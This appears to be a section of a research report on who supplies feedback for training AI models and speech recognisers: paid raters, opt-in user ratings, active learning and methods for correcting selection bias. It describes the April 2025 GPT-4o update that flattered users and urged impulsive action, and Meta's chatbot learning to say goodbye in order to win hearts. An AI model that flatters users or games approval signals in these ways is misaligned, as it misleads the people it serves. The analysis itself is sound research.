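OpenAI had few raters in its early projects. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 of them. It reports a range of nationalities, ages and educational backgrounds, but says the raters were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows that the contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the answers to a prompt. OpenAI's demographic survey was voluntary, so the published profile describes only the contractors who replied.

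These contractors had detailed instructions on judging helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which OpenAI revised during the project. How much a rater's background matters depends partly on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to new cases, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or have some authority to decide because they represent the public. A company that wants raters for the first role can check their answers against its own and drop those who disagree, without needing them to resemble its users, but the third role requires a random or representative sample. Coyne finds that developers mix these roles in practice and seldom say which they intend.

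We can learn more about raters from public datasets than from the companies' private ones. The oldest in this table is HH, which Anthropic built in 2022 to train models to be helpful and harmless.

| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with a sample balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | US, UK | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
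| Judgments linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |

The average HH rater made nearly 1,500 comparisons. The dataset doesn't link comparisons to raters, so nobody can use it to check whether a few raters had unusual tastes.

To widen the pool of raters, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid people born in 75 countries £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants, where workers outside the US and UK are concentrated in Europe and North America. To offset this, they ran 33 separate country studies with quotas. Their sample still leaned White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English. Paid recruitment therefore has its own selection bias. The developer can at least see that bias and set quotas to counter it, but can't set quotas for users who volunteer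 feedback by pressing a heart.

Kirk and colleagues then tested whether it matters who does the rating. They repeatedly drew 100 people from a representative US sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited everyone else. They did the same with 100 men, 100 white people and 100 people aged 45 or over. Letting only men choose gave worse results for the population than using a mixed group. Letting only white people choose appeared to give worse results for people who weren't white but slightly better results for the population as a whole, so a developer that looked only at the average would have counted it as an improvement.

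Participants saw answers to their opening message from up to four models. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time it appeared. The experiment compared finished models, though, and training a new model on each group's ratings might produce larger or smaller differences.

### When every answer on offer is similar

Even a representative group of raters can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found this problem to be common. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw everyday requests to a chatbot and picked a favourite from four answers that the researchers had chosen to express different values. For instance, someone struggling with a loss might want an answer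 that draws on their faith or one that doesn't.

People's preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests in English. Nearly all the answers leaned toward secular values and individual autonomy, and away from tradition and from economic and physical security. The range of these answers covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Raters usually choose among answers that a model wrote independently of one another. When a model wrote four answers this way, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time.

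To see what this does to training, Zhang and colleagues replaced the raters with a language model that always picked the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. This removed any shortage of traditional raters. Yet when the language model had to choose among PRISM's original answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more than before. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers together "that represent diverse values". When the choices were these answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about 70% to 90% of the time.

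Meta used this way of generating answers to build Community Alignment, hiring raters through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. For opt-in data, the result means that persuading under-served users to contribute won't necessarily train the next model to give them what they want. If the current model gives them two versions of the same unsuitable answer, developers can learn little from their choice about the answer they would have liked.

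### Few users rate anything

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that feedback became far more diverse once OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, since people in 193 countries could give it. But people who can rate answers don't necessarily do so, which means public access may not fix the problem of a narrow rater pool.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 Google software developers who regularly used the company's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, the developers gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. That is roughly one rating for every two developers, even though they had an obvious interest in better tools. The researchers attribute the low rate to people not wanting to interrupt their work.

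Users also give feedback in words. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in under 4% of them, much of it as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to giving feedback, including difficulty verifying an answer and explaining what is wrong with it. The study didn't test whether these difficulties are greater for people writing in a second language, but if they are, some under-served users will give less useful feedback even when they want to help.

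The amount of feedback found in chat logs depends heavily on what qualifies as feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) includes requests to rephrase, correct or add to an answer. By that definition, the user's second message contained feedback in 30 of 34 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a dataset of conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their logs.

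| Signal | How often it occurs |
| --- | --- |
| "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot | About 0.1% of its messages |
| Thumbs up or down from Google's developers | 0.6% of turns |
| Feedback in words to ChatGPT | Under 4% of conversations |
| Praise or annoyance in Google developers' messages | About 8% of turns |
| Any correction, rephrasing or request for more, in WildChat | 30 of 34 second messages |

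The common signals are harder to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers users praised were slightly more toxic than a random selection. Some users were praising the chatbot for doing something it should have refused to do. Using what users complained about to write better training answers helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### How Meta trained on hearts

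The first row of the table comes from an experiment in which Meta used the rarest of these signals, the heart, to train a model. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, collecting that many would take about 100 million messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, both shaped by paid experts' judgments.

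Meta then tried three versions of its chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 9.7% more | About 4% lower | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 28% more | About 16% lower | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, the 28% increase was 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. People tend to leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. As a result, the chatbot learned to say goodbye as well as to be pleasant. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time.

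Hearts clustered in a few kinds of conversation, such as bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. After training, they increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But Meta trained one model for everybody, and the model's tone became more cheerful overall. Someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet could get a chattier assistant because other people had enjoyed more social conversations.

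Han and colleagues labelled each answer 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it didn't. If someone never uses hearts, every answer they received is therefore in the training set as a 0, however much they liked it, rather than being left out as missing data. If such people ask for different things or like a different style, the reward model will learn to score that style low. The paper doesn't report hearts by age, language or country, so it's unclear whether this happened.

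### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the best-known failure of user feedback. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

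OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including fresher data, different handling of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", and these ratings probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

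OpenAI's tests before release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer that uses these ratings both to train a model and to test it is likely to miss behaviour that people enjoy at the time and regret later.

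This is good evidence that volunteered ratings can pull a model toward what pleases people in the moment. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once. It is not evidence that one group of users shaped the model at another's expense. OpenAI published nothing about who gave the ratings, and the flattery could have come from a taste that nearly all raters share. If so, ratings from a representative group of users would have had the same effect.

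In its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". One remedy it proposed was an opt-in testing phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a release. This would bring in more opinions, but from people even keener to give them than those who rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

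### Pleased raters and annoyed raters

Whether volunteered ratings under-represent badly served people depends on what prompts people to rate. For example, a chatbot might give 800,000 answers to group A, 90% of them good, and 200,000 answers to group B, 60% of them good, where both groups have the same rating habits.

| | People mostly rate when pleased | People mostly rate when annoyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
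| Chance of rating a good answer | 1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of rating a bad answer | 0.2% | 1% |
| Ratings from group A | 7,360 | 2,240 |
| Ratings from group B | 1,360 | 1,040 |
| Group B's share of ratings | 16% | 32% |

Group B receives 20% of the answers. If people are more likely to rate an answer when it pleases them, B is under-represented in the ratings, as the hypothesis about opt-in data predicts. If they are more likely to rate when annoyed, B is over-represented and supplies half of all negative ratings, which could draw the developer's attention to the users who need it most.

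Some feedback signals lean positive and others lean negative. A heart can only express pleasure. But in the Google study, an automatic classifier found a negative tone in about 7% of turns and a positive one in about 1%. Nam and colleagues suggest that people complain because complaining, unlike praise, can get them a better answer. A developer that trains on hearts and one that trains on complaints could therefore get opposite skews from the same users. The share of ratings that are positive is also a poor measure of overall quality, as a later section discusses.

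Dissatisfied users may soon leave and stop giving feedback. At Meta, people who gave a larger share of thumbs-down ratings on their first day were less likely to be active in their second week. Google's developers were also slightly less likely to return after a month of more negative messages (correlation 0.15). An under-served group could therefore be over-represented among a product's new users and nearly absent among its established ones.

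### Learning from copied answers

Because ratings are so sparse, developers are also interested in what people do with an answer, such as copying it. This takes no extra effort from the user, but it is hard to interpret when someone doesn't copy an answer. They may dislike it, or they may have read it and moved on.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from implicit feedback, such as whether a user copies an answer, in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they like it and are also disposed to act. One small neural network estimates the chance that a user likes the answer, another estimates the chance that the user is disposed to act, and each helps to train the other. The method then treats an answer that nobody copied as partly liked and partly disliked, instead of simply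 as bad.

For example, suppose the first network estimates a 60% chance that a user likes an answer. In a casual conversation, where people copy only 20% of the answers they like, the chance that the user liked the answer but didn't copy it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, and the total chance of no copy is 88%. An uncopied answer therefore still has a 48 / 88, or 55%, chance of being one the user liked, which is only slightly below the original 60%. For a factual question, where people copy 90% of the answers they like, the same calculation gives 13%, so the lack of a copy is much stronger evidence that the user didn't like the answer.

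The researchers tested the method on three public datasets by comparing its scores with the datasets' existing ratings. In UltraFeedback, one of the three, those ratings came from an AI model instead of people. The measure is R², the share of the variation in the ratings that the reward model accounts for.

| Dataset | Treating silence as dislike | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
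| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, something several older methods also avoid. Chatbots that Wang and colleagues trained with the new reward model also scored best on three safety tests. One chatbot's score on a test of resistance to harmful requests rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

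But these experiments used no real copies. The researchers took datasets of explicit ratings and hid most of the ratings according to probabilities they chose themselves. They prove that the method is unbiased if it correctly estimates who likes an answer and who acts on it, but real data may not be enough to estimate both correctly. Copies alone can't distinguish an answer that 60% of people like and 20% of those people copy from one that 20% like and 60% of those people copy, because both have a copy rate of 12%.

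ImplicitRM, too, corrects a bias between kinds of answer rather than kinds of people. It estimates the chance that a user will act on an answer from the text of the request and the answer. If older users write much like everyone else but rarely copy anything, the method cannot tell whether their inaction means dislike.

### Preferences that change from one day to the next

All of this assumes that people have preferences that ratings can record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often don't, but will still give an answer when asked to judge something. If so, a developer could recruit a perfectly representative sample of its users and still collect a lot of noise.

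Their most striking case comes from PRISM. One participant said "Hello", got "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which a participant's ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. In 25 of them, they judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have made up their mind on the spot. One participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it looked balanced the first time and evasive the second.

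These 44 cases were the inconsistent ones, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, is a better guide. On pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, 71% of people's ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30. Most people were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority of the ratings depended on wording. These figures come from only three pairs of requests.

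Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms also judged requests to be less harmful, by 13 points on average. Adding more raters with the same tendency wouldn't correct this, whereas random noise would matter less because it cancels out over many raters. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The researchers leave open whether removing such raters would produce a better chatbot, and inconsistency may sometimes come from honestly considering a hard question.

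Demographic and ideological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in ratings. This suggests that unstable ratings don't come mainly from one group, so a developer that screens out erratic raters wouldn't necessarily lose a particular kind of user. It also means that balancing a sample by age, gender and ethnicity won't fix the inconsistency.

The objection is strongest for contested or trivial questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, and many of the failures that under-served users encounter are of that kind. For example, someone who writes in Hindi and gets a garbled reply can tell that it's bad. In such cases, it still matters a great deal whether the people who get bad answers are among those who rate them.

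## Does choosing which examples to label narrow the gap?

Choosing which examples to label can narrow the gap, depending on how the developer chooses them. Labelling the examples with the least certain predictions helped under-represented groups in some tests but did worse than random choice in others. Searching specifically for examples from a badly served group is more promising, though the developer needs some way to identify the group. With any method, the developer can only label recordings that people chose to share.

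### The active learning loop

In active learning, a developer trains a model on a small labelled set and runs it on a large pool of unlabelled examples. The developer scores each example by how uncertain the model's prediction is, sends the most uncertain ones to people for labelling, and retrains the model on the enlarged set. The developer repeats this until the labelling budget runs out.

In the earlier example, the pool contains 240,000 people from group A and 20,000 from group B. Suppose each person has shared one clip and the developer can afford 10,000 labels. A random draw would include about 769 clips from B. If the recogniser has lower confidence on B's speech, and this makes each B clip four times as likely to be picked as each A clip, B gets about 2,500 labels and A gets about 7,500.

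Under the same power law as before, B's error would be about 30% lower than with the random draw, and A's would be about 6% higher. B would also make up 25% of the labelled data, more than its 20% share of users. A low consent rate may therefore do less damage when labels are scarcer than recordings.

*Advancing African-Accented English Speech Recognition* (Dossou, 2023) provides the best evidence from speech. Dossou ran each clip through a recogniser ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and used the variation in word error rate as a measure of uncertainty. Training began with 30% of the clips and added the most uncertain of the rest over three rounds. The final error rate on general speech was 10.1%, compared with 11.1% when the added clips were chosen at random. On clinical speech it was 24.6%, compared with 35.7%.

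This calculation used the correct transcripts, which a developer wouldn't have before labelling. In a more realistic version, Dossou compared the ten transcripts with one another and trained on the most typical of them. The error rates were 10.6% and 25.5%, still lower than with random clips. But every speaker in the pool had an African accent, so the experiment can't show whether the gap with other speakers narrowed.

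### When uncertainty points the wrong way

Active learning can select only examples from people who consented. In the earlier example, 2,000 of group B's 50,000 people with strong accents share recordings, so even labelling every clip adds nothing from the other 48,000.

A model can also be unsure because a recording is noisy, and labelling such recordings teaches it little. Danaee, Gaillochet and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation*, found a similar problem with synthetic brain scans. They trained a model to outline the left caudate, a structure deep in the brain, and gave half the scans an extra deformation there. When they chose scans to label by average uncertainty over the whole scan, they tended to pick scans without the deformation, which were easier. This was often worse than choosing at random for both accuracy and fairness,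 perhaps because irrelevant variation elsewhere in the scan dominated the average.

Measuring uncertainty only around the caudate worked much better. Giving extra weight to the group with worse results helped further, and the resulting gap was 75% to 86% smaller than with the whole-scan method. Choosing at random still often gave the best average accuracy.

Selecting examples by uncertainty also misses those on which a model is confidently wrong. If a recogniser confidently outputs "Boston" when a customer says "Austin", active learning won't send the clip to a person to label. Silcock and Löwe (2026) tested this problem with text in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. In one task, a classifier had to find hate speech against any religious group, but all its initial examples of hate speech targeted Muslims. In the other, it had to find world and sports news, but its initial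 positive examples were all world news. The table shows how much of the omitted material the classifier found after 1,000 more labels.

| Examples chosen for labelling | Hate speech against other religions | Sports news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 17% | 56% |
| Most uncertain | 2% | 90% |
| Least like the labelled examples | 55% | 91% |

The classifier classed hate speech against other religions as not hateful with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling rarely selected it. The method in the last row trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled examples from unlabelled ones, then picks the ones that look most clearly unlabelled. It worked far better, but with every method, fewer than a fifth of the classifier's flags were correct. Seeking unfamiliar examples doesn't always work, since another method that does so found only 16% of the omitted hate speech.

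Sports news was apparently easy to recognise once the classifier had seen a few examples. An accent missing from the first labelled set could resemble either case. Silcock and Löwe also found that the usual overall score hid these differences, so a developer could unknowingly choose a method that neglects a group.

Other results favour active learning. Danaee and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation of fraud detection by Weerts and colleagues, in which ordinary uncertainty sampling selected examples from under-represented groups and reduced differences in false accusations. For preference data, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) reports how far the worst-off group's outcome fell short of the best possible, where 1 means no shortfall. Actively choosing which pairs to compare lowered this figure from 1.091 to 1.080 for coffee ratings and from 1.099 to 1.070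 for completion ratings. The active and passive methods also scaled their scores differently, so the choice of pairs may not explain the whole improvement.

### Weights for a sample the developer skewed

Active learning deliberately produces an unrepresentative sample. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) corrects for this by choosing each example with a known probability p and counting it 1/p times in training. In the example above, each clip from B has a 12.5% chance of selection and a weight of 8, while each clip from A has a 3.125% chance and a weight of 32. The 2,500 selected clips from B then count as 20,000 and the 7,500 from A as 240,000, which restores the mix in the pool.

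Beygelzimer and colleagues set p, the probability of labeling an example, according to how much predictions for that example differ among the models that still fit the data. They prove that training converges on the best available model if p never falls below some fixed positive number. Some earlier methods could miss that model even with unlimited labels. If p is very small, though, one odd clip can distort the result, because each labeled example is weighted by 1/p.

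That method considers examples one at a time as they arrive. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for the more common case of a fixed pool, where each pick leaves fewer examples to choose from. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N examples:

weight = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Here q is the chance of picking that example at that point. If all the remaining examples have the same chance, the weight is 1. An example with a higher chance gets a lower weight.

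Correcting the bias doesn't always improve the model. The weights helped with linear regression, where every example affects the whole fitted line. But they slightly worsened most of the neural networks that Farquhar and colleagues trained on small images. Neural networks tend to fit their training examples too closely, which makes their errors look too low, while choosing hard examples makes errors look too high. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. The weights are usually worth using when testing a finished model.

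The weights also correct only for the developer's own choices. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains that they can do this because the algorithm's probability of selecting each example is known. A developer doesn't know how likely each user is to consent.

With opt-in data, weighting the labelled examples to match the volunteers can do harm. In the earlier example of the pause setting, the best compromise for all users was 0.7 seconds. If a quarter of the labelled examples come from people who pause longer, training without weights gives 0.75 seconds. Adding the weights returns those people to their share of the volunteers, 1 in 13, and lowers the setting to 0.58 seconds, because it removes the skew from active learning that had been offsetting the skew from consent.

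### Keeping only confident transcripts

Speech recognition developers often do the opposite of active learning. To save on human labelling, they have an existing recogniser transcribe the recordings, treat the transcripts with the highest confidence scores as correct, and train the next model on them. This discards the low-confidence clips that active learning would send to a person to label.

Machine transcripts with lower confidence scores contain more errors. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Score Guided Incremental and Speaker Adaptive Pseudo-Labeling*, ranked machine transcripts of dementia-assessment interviews by confidence score. The highest-scoring fifth had a word error rate of 7%, and the lowest-scoring fifth had a rate of 64%. In *Self-Training for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2019), dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of transcripts cut the new model's errors by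 about 5% on clean speech. Dropping 60% cut them by about 23% on noisier speech, but stricter filtering made the models worse in both cases.

Filters also remove recordings that contain no useful speech. Walker, Pedersen and colleagues at the call-analytics company Marchex reduced 35 million snippets of phone calls to between 2.5 and 5 million (*Semi-Supervised Model Training for Unbounded Conversational Speech Recognition*, 2017). The discarded snippets included hold music, phone tones and Spanish, much of it from automated menus. The recogniser had transcribed "para español" as "but i spend you own". A poor score alone doesn't show whether a recording is noise or speech that the recogniser never learned to transcribe.

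A filter could discard a larger share of clips from under-served speakers. Suppose 80% of group A's clips pass and 40% of group B's do. B's share of the data would then fall from 1 in 13 to 1 in 25, even though all of the speakers had agreed to share their clips.

Some parts of this argument have direct support. In *Large-scale ASR Domain Adaptation using Self- and Semi-supervised Learning* (2021), the recogniser tended to be more confident on audio like its own training data, and a filter dropped 24% of clips from the new kind of audio the recogniser was meant to learn. Overall error still fell slightly. At Amazon, as described earlier, the groups of voices with the lowest confidence had much higher error rates. Deng and colleagues warn that filtering can remove everything said by the people with the most severe speech difficulties, but they did not measure how often this happens. None of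 these studies compared each group's errors with and without a filter, so the claim that filtering widens the gap is still an inference.

The discarded clips can be the most useful ones if the transcripts are good enough. In work on Alexa, *Knowledge Distillation and Data Selection for Semi-Supervised Learning in CTC Acoustic Models* (Swarup, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) used a stronger recogniser to transcribe British and Indian English. Adding clips with lower confidence scores cut errors by up to 11.7% for British English and 9.7% for Indian English. Adding the clips with the highest scores cut them by only about 6% and 5%, because the model had little left to learn from easy clips. *StreamHear* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that discarding low-confidence transcripts never helped on two sets of company earnings calls, but it didn't report results by accent.

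A developer can also filter clips without dropping any speaker. Deng and colleagues ranked each speaker's clips, trained on everyone's clearest clips first, and used the improved model to transcribe the harder ones again. On English interviews, ordinary training on all the machine transcripts gave an error rate of 23.4%, and a conventional filter lowered it to 22.8%. The new method lowered it to about 22.5%, whether or not it eventually included the lowest-confidence fifth of each person's clips.

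### Searching for an accent

A developer that knows which accent it needs can search for it directly. In *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024), Kim, Lu and colleagues built an accent recogniser at Google and used it to find Indian-accented speech in a huge collection of YouTube audio. They then fine-tuned a speech recogniser on similar amounts of data chosen in different ways, with some American speech mixed in.

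| YouTube speech added | Word error rate on Indian accents |
| --- | --- |
| None (before fine-tuning) | 36.8% |
| Random, without Indian accents | 16.2% |
| Random | 15.2% |
| Indian accents found by clustering | 14.4% |
| Indian accents found by the accent recogniser | 13.7% |

Mining reduced errors by 10.0% relative to random selection. The clustering version, which grouped similar voices without any training examples labelled as Indian, reduced them by 5.3%. The gap narrowed because errors on American accents, the better-served group, stayed at about 12%.

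But most of the improvement came from training on speech without Indian accents, which cut the error rate by more than half. Data from other speakers therefore made up for much of the missing Indian-accented speech. The original model had learned only from audiobooks, so a recogniser already trained on varied speech would probably gain less.

Mining also depends on an accent recogniser that can fail on scarce accents. The first version Kim and colleagues trained identified none of the Irish or Scottish speakers correctly. The recogniser improved greatly when they started from a model already trained on a large collection of speech.

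### Always sampling from the worst-served group

A developer that knows which group each example belongs to can use the groups' errors to decide what to collect or label next. In *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) propose repeating three steps: measure each group's loss on a fixed comparison set, draw a new example from the group with the highest loss, and use it to adjust the model slightly. The final model is the average of the versions produced at each round.

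For simpler models such as linear and logistic regression, the method's highest group loss provably approaches the lowest achievable level. One part of the remaining excess loss halves each time the number of steps quadruples, and the other depends on the size of the smallest comparison set. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but the method also helped the worst-served group in a test with a small network that predicted whether patients would return to hospital.

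This often raises the error for the other groups. In the example of A and B, if both groups are equally hard to learn, the rule would keep favouring B until each group had about 5,000 labels. Their errors would then be equal, with B's about 43% lower than under random choice and A's about 20% higher. The average error over all users would be only 2% lower than under random choice, whereas giving B 2,500 labels would lower it by 6%.

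A group whose speech is inherently hard to transcribe could use up nearly all the labels with little benefit. To limit this, Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some examples from the whole population. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on predicting where people will travel, proposes a softer rule that gives more weight to groups with low accuracy and few people in the training data. The rule uses estimated group membership, so the developer needn't know anyone's actual group.

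With opt-in data, both the comparison set and the fresh examples come from volunteers. If B's volunteers mostly have mild accents, B's measured loss will be lower than the whole group's loss, and the developer will stop favouring B while the model still works badly for people with strong accents.

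## How can a developer measure errors among people who share nothing?

A developer can't calculate these errors from other people's data alone, but it can estimate them, or the range they fall in, by making assumptions about who declines. It can do better by paying a random sample of all users to take a test, which provides some evidence from people who would otherwise share nothing. To see which groups get worse results, it also needs some information about its users, and collecting it has its own risks.

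### Testing only on volunteers

Suppose a recogniser gets 10% of requests wrong for half of a group and 30% wrong for the other half. The better-served half consents at 30% and the worse-served half at 10%. The group's true error rate is 20%, but three-quarters of the volunteers come from the better-served half, so a test on volunteers gives:

(0.30 × 10% + 0.10 × 30%) / (0.30 + 0.10) = 15%

As with training data, more volunteers don't help. With one request from each of 20,000 volunteers, the result would still be 15%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

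As in the earlier feedback example, the test result can also improve while the model gets worse overall. If the next release cuts errors to 6% for the better-served half and raises them to 36% for the other half, the true error rate rises from 20% to 21% while the test result falls from 15% to 13.5%. The test result can improve even when the model hasn't changed. If consent in the worse-served half drops from 10% to 5%, the test result falls from 15% to about 12.9%.

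Without any assumptions about the 80% who declined, the developer can conclude only that the overall error rate is between 3% and 83%. It would be 3% if the recogniser made no errors for those users and 83% if it got every one of their requests wrong.

Post-stratification narrows this range by weighting each subgroup's results by its known share of the population. If the developer knows which half each volunteer belongs to and that the halves are equal in size, it can give their error rates of 10% and 30% equal weight and get the correct 20%. This works only if the data are missing "at random", meaning that the subgroups account for the difference between people who share and people who decline. Suppose the worse-served half has strong accents, which are equally common at every age. A developer that post-stratified by age would still get 15%.

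### Estimating quality from a few ratings

Chatbot developers have a similar problem because users rate only some answers. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to estimate the share of all of a chatbot's answers that are good from such partial ratings. They took 5,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers to each request and a GPT-4 score for every answer. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% of the answers did.

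The researchers simulated who would respond in this experiment, and no real users rated anything. They gave satisfied users a 2% to 12% chance of rating an answer, depending on the topic, and made dissatisfied users one to ten times as likely to respond. Overall, 16.7% of answers got a rating, far more than the 0.6% of turns that Google's developers rated.

The researchers used software to convert each request into numbers representing its meaning and sort similar requests into 18 topics. They dropped the roughly 49% of requests that didn't fit any topic. They then estimated quality within each topic and averaged the results, weighting each topic by its share of the remaining conversations.

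| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
| --- | --- |
| Average of the raw ratings | 26.2% |
| Post-stratification by topic | 36.4% |
| Also allowing for different response rates, with weak assumptions about them | 30.0% |
| The same, with more specific assumptions | 54.8% |
| True share | 62.5% |

Post-stratification corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings, but dissatisfied users are still over-represented within each topic, and a developer can't tell by how much from the ratings alone. Suppose 1,000 answers on a topic get 30 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down. Those counts would result if half of the answers were good and all users rated 6% of the time, but also if 75% were good and satisfied users rated 4% of the time and dissatisfied users 12%.

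The most accurate version assumes that satisfied users rate about 7% of answers and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate one, and it allows a wide margin around both figures. Its estimate missed the true share by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 37.6% to 72.0%. The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times with new response rates. The interval contained the true share every time but was typically 40 points wide.

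These assumptions suited the simulation unusually well, since 7% is the midpoint of the 2% to 12% range the researchers chose. When they made dissatisfied users no more likely to respond than satisfied ones, the method corrected for a skew that didn't exist. Its estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the raw average was off by 2.5.

A real developer would have to estimate the response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest starting from the counts on a dashboard and assuming that about half of all answers are good. If 5% of answers get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down, this implies that satisfied users rate 10% of the time and dissatisfied users 20%. But using those rates to calculate the share of good answers gives 50%, which the developer had already assumed. The researchers reply that the procedure isn't circular, because the margins are wide enough to cover any plausible level of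 quality.

The procedure seems more useful for tracking change. If a later release gets 6% thumbs up and 8% thumbs down, and people's rating habits haven't changed, the share of good answers has risen from 50% to 60%. The starting level remains a guess until people judge a sample of answers, a check the researchers recommend.

The method also needs the text of unrated conversations to work out how common each topic is. It can therefore help with users who share conversations without rating them, but not with people who share nothing.

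### An upper limit on the damage

A developer can try to work out how large the error could be instead of estimating it exactly. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) do this in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* for models trained on an unrepresentative set of patients, such as those from one hospital.

Their method needs detailed records on the people in the data, including the traits that affected whether they got in. For the wider population it needs much less: individual records of at least one of those traits, such as age or income from a census, and the mean and variance of the others. The bound is:

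average loss in the population ≤ average over people in the data of (w × φ × loss)

Here w is the ordinary reweighting factor, which is how common a person's known traits are in the population divided by how common they are in the data. The factor φ covers traits whose exact mix in the population is unknown. For each case, φ is the case's likelihood under the values of those traits that make it most likely, divided by its likelihood in the data.

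In the example with the two halves, suppose the developer knows which volunteers have strong accents but not how common strong accents are among all users. The error rate is 30% for people with strong accents and 15% for volunteers overall, so φ is 2 for errors. The bound is therefore 2 × 15% = 30%, which is what the error rate would be if everyone had a strong accent. This is above the true 20%, but far more useful than a limit of 83%.

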